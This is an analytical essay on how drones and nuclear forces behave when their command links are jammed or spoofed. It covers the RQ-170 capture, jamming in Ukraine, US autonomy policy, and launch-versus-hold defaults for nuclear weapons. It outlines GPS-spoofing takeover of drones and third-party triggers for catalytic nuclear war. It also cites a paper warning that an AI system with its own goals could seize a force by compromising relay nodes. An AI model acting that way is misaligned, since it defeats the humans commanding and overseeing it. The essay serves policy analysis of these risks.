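In December 2011 Iranian state television showed a nearly intact American RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy surveillance drone that the CIA had been operating from Afghanistan. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, an unnamed Iranian engineer said that Iranian specialists had jammed the link to its operators, which forced it onto autopilot, and had then fed it false satellite-navigation signals. The drone supposedly landed in Iran as if it were landing at its home base. He said its underside was damaged because the altitudes of the two sites differed by a few meters.

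If this is true, Iran used the aircraft's hold default to capture it. The engineer said the specialists had learned the method partly by studying less advanced American drones that Iran had captured or shot down.

General Norton Schwartz, the head of the US Air Force, denied to Reuters that Iran had anything to do with the loss, according to SecurityWeek's *Air Force Says Iran Didn’t Down Captured Drone*. He said the Air Force knew the cause but wouldn't release details, and that investigators had looked at a combination of pilot error and technical malfunctions. Both governments had an interest in their own version, and neither published evidence to settle the matter.

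Outside specialists disagreed about whether Iran could have faked the drone's satellite navigation signals. Robert Densmore, a former electronic warfare specialist in the US Navy, told The Christian Science Monitor that even military satellite navigation was very susceptible to manipulation. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012), by engineers at the University of Texas, called the Iranian claims "highly questionable" because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals, which are extremely difficult to fake. But the paper also mentioned a conjecture that the drone was programmed to fall back on civilian signals when it lost the military ones, in which case Iran could have jammed the military signals and faked the civilian ones.

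The RQ-170's lost-link behavior also makes it harder to explain how Iran could have landed the drone with false GPS coordinates. According to The Aviationist's *Captured U.S. stealthy drone was hijacked exploiting GPS vulnerability* (2011), an RQ-170 that lost contact would circle until the link came back or the fuel ran out. It would not land at its base by itself, because wind and traffic made that too uncertain. If so, false coordinates could have moved the circle into Iran but would not have made the drone land, so Iran would have needed some further control over it or a lucky crash.

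The Texas engineers did show that false navigation signals can take over a civilian drone. In June 2012, at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security, they tested their equipment at White Sands, New Mexico, on a ten-pound drone of the kind police forces use. It hovered about 60 feet above the ground, about 620 meters from the transmitter. The false signals made its position appear to drift, and its autopilot moved it the opposite way to compensate. In the last three demonstrations, the engineers forced it sharply downward. A safety pilot stood by to keep it from drifting out of control.

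The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) called this the first known unequivocal demonstration that such a takeover was possible, and said the Iranian case had "underscored — but not proven" the danger. The test drone used unencrypted civilian signals, hovered in one place and belonged to the researchers attacking it. Shepard and colleagues concluded that it is fairly easy to crash a drone this way but hard to control it precisely. Landing a large stealth aircraft almost undamaged would have needed precise control, so the experiment makes Iran's general claim more plausible but adds little support for its account of the landing.

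The conjecture about civilian signals is useful even if Iran never did this, because it describes a drone with two defaults, one for losing its operator and another for losing its trusted navigation signal. The second would have switched the drone to civilian signals, which anyone could imitate. The Texas engineers recommended that drones be able to detect false signals and have a suitable way to fly without satellite navigation. Flying without it would be a safer second default, but it also has to work when the enemy knows about it.

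### Jamming in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine use large numbers of small attack drones that pilots steer into their targets by live video. A jammer near the target can break the radio link in the last seconds of flight. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends. The British military analysts Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian drones of this type failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the pilot's skill. Jamming caused only some of these failures.

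A pilot who loses the link to one of these drones usually loses the drone too. Its battery lasts only minutes and it may be flying low over enemy troops, so circling or returning home is rarely realistic. Both sides have looked for ways to finish the attack despite jamming, and the two main solutions affect human control in opposite ways.

One way to resist jamming is to replace the radio with a cable. A fiber-optic drone unreels a thin glass fiber behind it, which carries video to the pilot and commands back to the drone. Russia began using these drones widely in 2024, and Ukraine followed. A jammer can't drown out the signal in the fiber, so the pilot can still steer away from the target at the last moment. But the spool adds weight, the fiber can snag or break, and the drone can't fly farther than its cable. In 2025 many carried 10 to 20 kilometers of fiber, and some carried more.

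The other solution is onboard guidance. The pilot marks a target on the video, and a small computer on the drone tracks it and steers through the final few hundred meters. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar, who studies Ukraine's use of military AI, reported that autonomous navigation could raise the rate of successful attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Her starting figure is lower than the 20–40% that Watling and Reynolds's estimate implies, perhaps because a drone can reach its target and still miss. The size of the improvement may therefore depend a lot on what counts as a success, but even half the reported gain would matter to an army that loses most of its drones.

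When a drone has onboard guidance, jamming its radio can leave the strike under way while cutting off the only person who might call it off. Imagine that a pilot marks a military truck and a civilian bus pulls up beside it three seconds before impact. With a fiber-optic link, the pilot can still turn the drone away. With an ordinary radio drone, jamming would probably have spoiled the attack before then. With onboard guidance and a jammed radio, the drone hits the truck, and the pilot can't prevent it even if the last picture showed the bus arriving.

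The soldiers in the truck would still turn the jammer on, because they don't know which kind of drone is coming and jamming protects them from the many drones that still depend on radio. But the change in the drones makes some of the jamming pointless or harmful.

Ukraine's military intelligence service said in June 2025 that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and choose targets without an operator. This was Ukraine's description of its enemy's equipment, and it doesn't establish how often Russia used the drone that way or how well it chose. The motive isn't unique to Russia. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for American legislators, gives the ability to operate with poor or no communications as the expected military benefit of lethal autonomous weapons.

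Long-range drones show the same adaptation on a larger scale. Russia sends many of its Shahed-type drones to coordinates that crews enter before launch, so there may be no operator's link to cut. Ukraine has instead attacked the satellite navigation the drones depend on, and some have strayed as far as Belarus. Russia has responded by fitting antennas that are harder to jam.

### What the American rule requires

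The United States wrote a rule for lost links years before jamming changed the drones in Ukraine. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually known as Directive 3000.09, distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a human operator has selected, from autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets by themselves once activated. The directive required designers to ensure that if communications failed or deteriorated, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle could engage only targets that an authorized operator had already selected.

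The rule barred a drone from searching for targets on its own but allowed it to continue to a target a human had chosen. The onboard guidance that pilots use in Ukraine would comply, even though the pilot can't call off the attack once the link fails.

Weapons could still be allowed to search alone. A weapon outside the rule needed approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before deployment. The deputy secretary could waive that review in urgent cases.

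The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) drops the first version's sentence about lost communications but has a similar effect less directly. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review only if it has no mode designed to operate autonomously. A drone that switches to searching for targets when it loses contact has such a mode, so it would need approval. Any target group the operator chooses before the link fails must also be discrete, such as a particular formation of tanks. Choosing "enemy tanks" in general doesn't meet the definition of semi-autonomous.

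Under another provision, a weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its operators intended must end the attack or get further input from an operator. A drone without a link can't get that input, so it can continue within those limits but must break off if it can't finish within them. Its default therefore changes with time and distance, which is sensible for a weapon whose information is getting older.

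The directive explicitly rejects a pure hold default. It lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, and says that minimizing failures does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". The Pentagon accepts some risk of mistakes so that its weapons still work under attack.

The directive's rules for supervised defensive weapons are harder to apply when the link fails. Some of these weapons can shoot at incoming threats without the senior review, and the 2023 text allows them to be located away from the installation they defend. Designers must ensure the operator can stop an attack even if the system fails. But the directive lists jamming as a cause of failure, and a remote operator needs a network to stop the weapon. Taken literally, the requirement calls for either a backup link that survives the jamming or a weapon that stops attacking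 when the link fails, and the directive doesn't specify which.

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized a different deletion. The 2012 text warned of failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", and the 2023 text dropped those words. A Pentagon official told campaigners that the aim was technical accuracy. The 2023 text still requires safeguards against unauthorized parties interfering with a weapon, so this deletion probably matters less than the loss of the explicit rule about communications. Neither version would have covered the RQ-170, because the directive excludes unarmed aircraft.

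The directive may have changed again by December 2026. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The Pentagon, which now also uses the name Department of War, still listed the January 2023 version in its official *DoW Issuances* on 13 August, about three weeks before the deadline. That is the latest version the public record confirms. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Secretary must tell the congressional defense committees about any change within 30 days and explain it.

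### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a UN convention on conventional weapons, but no agreed international rule covers what such a weapon must do when it loses its link. In 2023 the group of government experts concluded that states should, when necessary, limit a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation. Its conclusions don't mention lost communications, but time and area limits would still restrict a drone that had lost contact, much as they do in the American directive.

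Governments agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules, The Science Diplomat reported that month. Experts have two years to draft them, and governments haven't decided whether the rules will be legally binding.

The drafters will face the lost-link problem even if they never use the term. Human Rights Watch wants a ban on weapons that select and engage targets without "meaningful human control". If that control includes the power to intervene during an attack, a weapon has to stop when an enemy jams it, and jamming becomes a reliable defense. If choosing the target and setting limits beforehand is enough control, the weapon can finish the attack without a link. States that expect heavy jamming have a strong reason to prefer the second reading.

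### Authenticated orders and divided control

A single command system may soon direct hundreds of drones. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, a paper for the research organization Forethought, Torges (2026) warns that replacing officers and soldiers with software concentrates control. People in a chain of command can question an order, delay it or refuse it if it is plainly illegal. Software that obeys perfectly would pass a bad order on. An enemy hacker, a coup plotter or an AI system with goals of its own could then take control of much of a force by compromising a few of the people or machines that relay orders.

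Torges proposes borrowing safeguards from nuclear command. Weapons should act only on orders they can authenticate cryptographically. Each node should be able to reach only a limited part of the force, and the nodes should not all share one weakness. Torges also wants checks on the people at the top, such as requiring more than one party to commit the force.

As with nuclear orders, authentication would stop an enemy from impersonating a drone's operator, but not from jamming the link to trigger the lost-link behavior. The argument for authenticating orders also applies to navigation signals, because whoever controls those signals can influence where a drone goes when it has lost its operator and is flying home by satellite navigation.

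Dividing control limits the damage when authentication fails. If one control center directs 1,000 drones, an enemy with a 5% chance of taking it over has a 5% chance of taking them all. If 20 centers direct 50 drones each, with the same independent chance against each center, the enemy has a 64% chance of taking over at least one. The average loss is 50 drones in both cases, but with 20 centers the chance of losing at least half the force is less than one in ten million. Giving all 20 centers the same flawed software would remove most of this protection, because one attack might work against every center.

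A shared lost-link rule is the same kind of weakness. If every drone returns to base when it loses contact, an enemy with enough jamming can send the whole fleet home, however well the designers have protected its orders. A commander could vary the rule so that some drones return while others finish an attack on a chosen target, and the enemy could no longer count on one result. But this only helps if every rule is acceptable, because an enemy can keep jamming until it triggers the worst one.

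Torges expects commanders to welcome authentication and divided control because these protect their own authority. The war in Ukraine suggests a limit to this. Armies there have accepted drones that their pilots can't call off, because the alternative was often to lose the drone. Commanders may want to keep control of the whole force and still give up control of a single weapon for its last few seconds.

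### From drones to nuclear weapons

Drone warfare supports the assumption that attackers will learn a default and exploit what it depends on, but it also shows that defenders change the default in response. When jamming made stopping on silence too great a disadvantage, both sides in Ukraine looked for weapons that could continue. Similarly, teams in the war game by Schneider and colleagues often chose predelegation or automatic launch when they learned that their nuclear command was vulnerable. An attacker that plans to paralyze a hold-default force may therefore find that the defender changes the default once the attacks begin.

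The pressure to remove the human decision is weaker for some nuclear forces because a hidden submarine has weeks to recover its link, while a small attack drone has minutes. A defender can also keep the human decision and improve the link instead, as with fiber-optic drones. Buried cables can similarly improve the link to missile silos, though not to a submarine.

Other lessons from drones don't carry over to nuclear forces because nuclear forces lose contact so rarely. If a flaw made a drone attack the wrong target in one of every 1,000 lost links, an army that lost contact with thousands of drones a week would soon notice. In a nuclear force that lost contact once a decade, a flaw of the same size would take 10,000 years, on average, to show up. The force's enemies also can't safely cut the link to see what happens, so they may enter a crisis confident but mistaken about what the force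 does when it loses contact.

A mistake with nuclear weapons would also do far more harm than a mistake with drones. A drone that strikes the wrong vehicle may kill several people, but engineers can change the software before the next flight. Dividing control among separate centers protects much less when the weapons are nuclear. If 1,000 drones were split evenly among 20 control centers, losing one center would mean losing 50 drones. If 1,000 nuclear warheads were split the same way and one center launched because it had lost contact with command, it would launch 50 warheads.

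## Who gains from forcing a launch, and who gains from preventing one

A soldier in Ukraine who jams a drone runs little extra risk, but a state that cuts a nuclear command link may bring missiles down on its own cities. Defenders of a launch default cite this risk to argue that nobody would set off weapons aimed at themselves. Defenders of a hold default similarly argue that nobody would bet their survival on blocking an order. Whether either argument works depends on who cuts the link.

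| Who or what cuts the link | What a launch default offers them | What a hold default offers them | Would they bear the consequences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state planning a disarming first strike | Nothing. Silence brings on the retaliation it wants to avoid. | A chance to escape retaliation | Yes, from every weapon that got through |
| A state fighting a limited conventional war | Nothing, and it could trigger a launch by mistake. | Freedom to attack shared satellites and radios at less risk | Yes, but it might not see them coming |
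| A third party that wants two others to fight | A war, if it can get past the gates | Very little | Perhaps not |
| A saboteur | A war, if the other conditions are met | Something useful only to an accomplice who attacks | Perhaps, but some wouldn't care |
| Nobody (an accident) | A launch that nobody wanted | Usually no harm | There is nobody to deter |

### States that would be hit themselves

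Only a state planning a first strike has a strong reason to prevent a launch, and it would have to accept the risk that a surviving weapon hits one of its cities. McGeorge Bundy, quoted in Boyd (2016), thought political leaders would see it as "a catastrophic blunder" to make a decision that brought even one hydrogen bomb down on one of their cities. Horowitz and colleagues similarly argue that even a low probability of one weapon surviving could deter an attack.

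Silencing a large country's command system would also take a huge attack. Hayes (2018), in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*, summarizes a 1987 study by Ashton Carter, later the US defense secretary. Carter roughly estimated that the Soviet Union might want to hit about 2,300 American command posts, communication sites and sensors, compared with about 1,600 targets in the nuclear forces themselves. He concluded that enough would survive for "self-directed" parts of the force to retaliate massively, even if late. Under a strict hold default, however, forces could not direct themselves, so his conclusion depended partly on crews who would act without orders.

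The victim's allies may retaliate too. According to *Second Centers of Nuclear Decisionmaking* (Hoell, 2026), British and French nuclear forces have their own chains of command, so an attacker that eliminated one ally's forces could still face another's. This risk makes decapitation less attractive without requiring any weapon to launch when command falls silent, but it only helps countries with nuclear-armed allies.

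A government might still gamble if it thought the alternative was worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that states have fought preventive wars because they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. It says China and the United States probably would not attack each other's data centers, since both have nuclear weapons, but that either could risk nuclear war to stop the other from gaining such an advantage through AI. A government with that fear would be much more tempted than usual to exploit a weak command link.

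A state fighting a limited conventional war wants to weaken its enemy's conventional forces without the war going nuclear. If the enemy has a hold default, the state has more freedom to attack equipment that its enemy's nuclear and conventional forces share. Under a launch default, those attacks could accidentally start a nuclear war, which is the risk that worries Acton.

A launch default might help its owner in such a war. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a state facing stronger conventional forces could use uncertainty about what would trigger an automated launch to limit attacks on itself. A country defending itself could use this uncertainty for protection, but so could a country that had invaded its neighbor.

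### Third parties that want others to fight

A *third-party trigger* is an act by one actor that causes war between two others. Scholars call the result *catalytic war*, by analogy with a chemical catalyst, which speeds up a reaction without being consumed.

According to Hayes (2018), in *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War*, American strategists in the 1950s feared that a small nuclear power, by which they mostly meant China, would start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, reasoned that the instigator would gain relative power because it would be the least damaged country at the end. Donald Kobe set the problem out formally in *A theory of catalytic war* (1962). For each country, he drew up tables of suspicion, retaliation, destruction, casualties and the usefulness of such a war.

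The instigator's plan depends on the victim making mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the victim blames the intended country 30% of the time, and in 30% of those cases strikes back before discovering the truth. The plan then works 9% of the time, and in the other 91% the instigator has provoked a nuclear power that can still investigate.

With a launch default, the third party doesn't need either mistake. The missiles already have targets, normally in the main rival's territory, so it doesn't have to plant evidence against anyone. Nobody investigates before the missiles leave. The third party still has to silence the link and get past any gates.

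Fear of catalytic war faded in the 1960s, because both superpowers could by then devastate any country that tried to start one. Hayes says the fear returned when the Soviet Union collapsed and left several states with nuclear weapons almost overnight, and when India, Pakistan and North Korea built their own. He is now more concerned about terrorists, because nuclear states have the least direct control over them. He cites estimates of 0.1% to 1% a year for the chance of nuclear war between states, but says these have no objective basis.

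Hayes worries about a terrorist attack that comes when nuclear states are already close to fighting, though he doesn't think terrorist attacks would automatically lead to nuclear war. Peczeli (2023), in *How do non state entities taking actions in a crisis or conflict impact escalation and deterrence*, also focuses on situations where tensions are already high. For a system like Perimeter, the worst case would be a terrorist bomb that destroyed the capital after the leaders had activated the system. The explosion and the loss of contact would both be real, although no state had attacked.

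#### Johnson's argument about AI

The political scientist James Johnson revived the subject of catalytic war in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (2021). He argues that AI and other digital tools are making it a more accessible option for a hostile group than obtaining a nuclear weapon or even a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material. He concedes that many people had considered catalytic war unworkable.

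*Artificial intelligence, autonomy, and the risk of catalytic nuclear war*, Johnson's own summary at the Modern War Institute, begins with a hoax from 2016. A website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. Pakistan's defense minister responded with a thinly veiled nuclear threat, reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. Israel's defense ministry then exposed the report as fiction, and the exchange escalated no further.

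Johnson then describes three imaginary routes to war. In one, a group attacks two rival states through their networks so that each blames the other, and one of them strikes first. In another, somebody floods social media with false satellite images of a country's mobile missile launchers on the move, and its rival attacks. In the third, hired hackers slip a deepfake video of generals plotting a nuclear strike into another country's AI-assisted intelligence system. Johnson admits that these stories could end differently, since other AI systems might expose the fakes in time or the accused state might reassure its rival privately. He also thinks breaking into early-warning systems is probably beyond less sophisticated groups, though he expects AI to make it easier.

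In all three stories, a deceived government decides to attack, and nobody has to cut a command link. Such deception endangers a force that holds by default as much as one that launches by default, so it isn't really an argument for either. It matters more when an adversary also silences command. Jamming can't make leaders activate a system like Perimeter, but a convincing hoax might frighten them into it, and the adversary could then start jamming.

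Horowitz and colleagues describe a third-party trigger that relies less on persuasion. While two nuclear states are fighting a limited conventional war, a third party hacks an autonomous weapon that one of them is using and redirects it to a target that the weapon's owner had been sparing. During heavy fighting, the victim has very little time to work out who chose the target.

The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023) called Johnson's later book, *AI and the Bomb*, the most important on preventing nuclear war in recent years. The best objections to his work come from research on related questions. Dozens of real wars and crises involving nuclear states have passed without the use of nuclear weapons, yet scenarios often include it. *Politically unthinkable* (2024) argues that this is because the scenarios depend on military capabilities and neglect politics. This is a fair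 criticism of Johnson's stories, in which governments attack nuclear-armed rivals based on material they can't verify, and nobody asks what they hope to gain.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) judges that AI is somewhat likely to increase the risk of smaller conflicts drawing in the great powers, but leaves several objections unresolved. Governments can use deniability to avoid escalating, since a state that isn't sure who attacked it can choose not to treat the attack as an act of war. The superpowers also calmed several Cold War crises, and AI may help with crisis management as much as it hinders it.

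These are good reasons to doubt that a hoax could push two governments into nuclear war. They are less reassuring about a launch default, because deniability and diplomacy only restrain people who still have a decision to make. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* also attributes the lack of a great-power war to successful management rather than low risk. That management required working communication channels and hours to decide, and a launch default may allow neither.

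A third-party state might escape the missiles and still face famine from nuclear winter. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras, 2019) warns that nuclear winter could kill more people than the better understood effects of the explosions. A state that understood this would have little reason to want a large nuclear war anywhere, but this danger would not deter a group that wanted civilization to collapse.

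### Saboteurs and accidents

Under a hold default, disabling a transmitter matters only if somebody attacks before engineers repair it, so a saboteur needs an accomplice with nuclear weapons. Under a launch default, the same sabotage might start a war without an accomplice. An insider is more likely than an outsider to know how long the silence must last to trigger a launch and what other conditions apply.

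Hayes borrows a distinction between opportunist terrorists, who want quick results, and patient ones, who will prepare for years to strike a strategic blow. A patient saboteur would threaten a launch default with gates more, because he could wait until leaders activated the system in a crisis.

Accidents are a danger almost entirely under a launch default. Threats of retaliation cannot prevent accidents such as the failure of a circuit card. Barrett includes training exercises and weather among the things that a state could mistake for an attack. Under a hold default, an accidental silence does harm only if the government needs to send an order while it lasts. If the link failed for one hour a year and an attack came at a random time that year, the chance that they would coincide would be about one in 8,800. An enemy that learned of the failure could choose to attack during that hour, but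 only if its forces were ready.

None of this means that a hold default is safer. Third parties and saboteurs may never succeed, and a disarming attack might be more likely than all the other cases combined.

### A break-even calculation

A first comparison of the two defaults needs only three quantities. Let *f* be the number of false silences per year, *s* the chance that any one of them passes the remaining gates and causes a launch, and *d* the extra yearly chance of a disarming attack caused by a hold default. A launch default causes about *f* × *s* mistaken launches a year, and a hold default causes about *d* extra attacks a year. If the two disasters are equally bad, the hold default is safer when *f* × *s* is greater than *d*.

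Suppose *f* is 0.05, or one false silence every 20 years, and *d* is 0.001, or one extra attack every 1,000 years. These numbers are invented. The two defaults are equally dangerous when *s* is 0.001/0.05, or 0.02.

| Chance that a false silence causes a launch (*s*) | Mistaken launches under a launch default | Chance of at least one in 50 years | Chance of an extra attack in 50 years under a hold default | Safer default |
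|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | One in 2,000 years | 2.5% | 4.9% | Launch |
| 0.02 | One in 1,000 years | 4.9% | 4.9% | Neither |
| 0.1 | One in 200 years | 22% | 4.9% | Hold |

In *Prove It*, McDonnell (2018) asked the American government for a comparison of this kind. That year's Nuclear Posture Review warned of a surprise attack and called for some forces to be ready to launch promptly, but McDonnell complained that it never compared the danger of such an attack with the danger that this readiness would lead to a mistaken launch. He was writing about launching on warning, but launching on silence requires the same kind of comparison.

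McDonnell thought a surprise attack on the United States was unlikely, because its submarines could destroy any attacker and it had many ways to contact those submarines. If *d* were therefore only 0.00001, a launch default would be safer only if fewer than one false silence in 5,000 caused a launch. For a country with a few known command posts and a hostile neighbor, *d* might be 0.01, and a launch default would be safer even if one false silence in six caused a launch. Governments do seem to differ in this way. Horowitz and colleagues report that Chinese officials worry more about failing to notice a real attack, while American officials worry more about false alarms.

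*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) contains the closest published model, but that model covers false alarms of a missile attack rather than false silences. It treats alarms as random events and uses fault trees, which diagram the failures that must combine to produce an accident. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett) lists 14 ways a nuclear war could begin, and the comparison of *f* × *s* with *d* covers only a few of them.

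Nobody knows the real numbers. Hellman, who applies engineering risk analysis to nuclear deterrence, argues that estimates can be useful even if accurate only to within a factor of ten or a hundred. That is true when one risk is thousands of times larger than the other. But changing *s* by a factor of ten in the table reverses the answer, so estimates that rough would not settle a close case.

### Where the calculation fails

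Attackers can raise *f* once they know the rule. Suppose third parties and saboteurs learn of the launch default and silence the link once every ten years. Together with the accidents, that raises *f* to 0.15 and lowers the break-even value of *s* from 0.02 to about 0.007. These silences would also be more dangerous than ordinary faults, because the attackers would try to cause them when the other gates were open. But states that would be hit might take more care not to disturb the link, which would lower *f*. Records of past equipment failures don't show which effect would be larger.

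A crisis can make several gates fail at once. In the false-alarm model, a launch is more likely during high tension because people are readier to believe that an alarm is real, according to a summary on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Suppose that four out of five false silences happen in calm periods, when only one in 1,000 would cause a launch, and the rest happen in crises, when one in two would. Engineers who tested the system in peacetime would measure an *s* of 0.001, far below the break-even point. The true average would be about 0.1, five times the break-even point.

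Adding sensors may not fix this. According to Hayes's summary, Carter found that conflicting data was normal in the American warning system, and warned that too much redundancy could make both missed attacks and false alarms more likely. Disarming attacks are also more likely in a crisis, so *d* rises. A yearly average does not show how both risks change.

The launch default deters attacks only if potential attackers believe in it. Suppose it would deter only a quarter of them, because the rest have never heard of it or think it is a bluff. It then prevents only 0.00025 attacks a year instead of 0.001. With *s* at 0.01, the launch default was ahead in the table, but now it causes twice as many disasters as it prevents. If it is completely secret, it deters no attacks, though it might still calm the leaders of the country that has it, as Perimeter's designers hoped.

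### When the two failures cost different amounts

A mistaken launch starts a nuclear war between countries that might have stayed at peace, and the country it hits will probably retaliate. If a country's weapons hold by default, an attacker who blocks the order to launch can strike without retaliation, and the attack may devastate only one country.

If a mistaken launch does harm *L* and an invited attack does harm *A*, the hold default is safer when *f* × *s* × *L* is greater than *d* × *A*. Suppose *L* is twice *A*, because two countries suffer instead of one. The break-even value of *s* then falls to 0.01, and the two defaults become equally safe in the case where the launch default had been safer. The real ratio could be much larger. Scouras stresses that the consequences of nuclear war are highly uncertain, and a war that burned many cities could cause famine in countries outside the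 war. But a government that counted only its own citizens might think the two disasters about equally bad, since its own country would be hit either way.

Some attacks would happen under either default. In those cases, deterrence has already failed, and under a hold default the victim loses only its retaliation. People disagree about whether that is a loss at all.

On one view, retaliation isn't justified once an attack has happened. The threat was meant to prevent the attack, and killing millions of people in the attacker's country won't bring anyone back. It may also provoke further strikes on the survivors. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) argues that some arsenals and doctrines are too likely to cause a catastrophe that would be "strategically and legally indefensible", though it doesn't reject all retaliation. An automatic launch of every weapon that still works would probably be such a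 catastrophe.

Others argue that deterrence can still matter after a war has begun. An attacker may have weapons left and cities it wants to keep, so retaliating for the first attack might deter further ones. Strategists call this intra-war deterrence, and American officials have returned to it as the risk of regional nuclear crises has grown, according to The Republic of Agora (2024). Kahn thought it irresponsible and even immoral for a government to rely on deterrence without a plan for its failure. He saw nuclear weapons as justified only to "deter, balance, or correct" their use by others, according to a summary by the Rising Powers Initiative. Retaliation could also discourage other countries from launching similar attacks later.

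These serious arguments for being able to retaliate are mostly arguments for having someone alive to direct the retaliation. Intra-war deterrence gives the enemy a reason to stop, so somebody must be able to choose a limited response, hold the remaining weapons back and negotiate. A launch default that fires everything leaves nothing to bargain with. Horowitz and colleagues describe a similar problem with Russia's nuclear torpedo, which could take more than two days to reach New York from the Barents Sea. If Moscow couldn't recall it, the two governments might be trying to end the war while the torpedo was still on its way.

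A government that values the threat but sees no point in carrying it out could bluff by announcing a launch default and secretly building a hold default, to deter attackers without letting a broken cable start a war. An enemy would find it hard to prove the announcement false, but someone who maintained the system might reveal the truth. A bluff that worked would also give an enemy the same reason to destroy the missiles first as a real launch default would.
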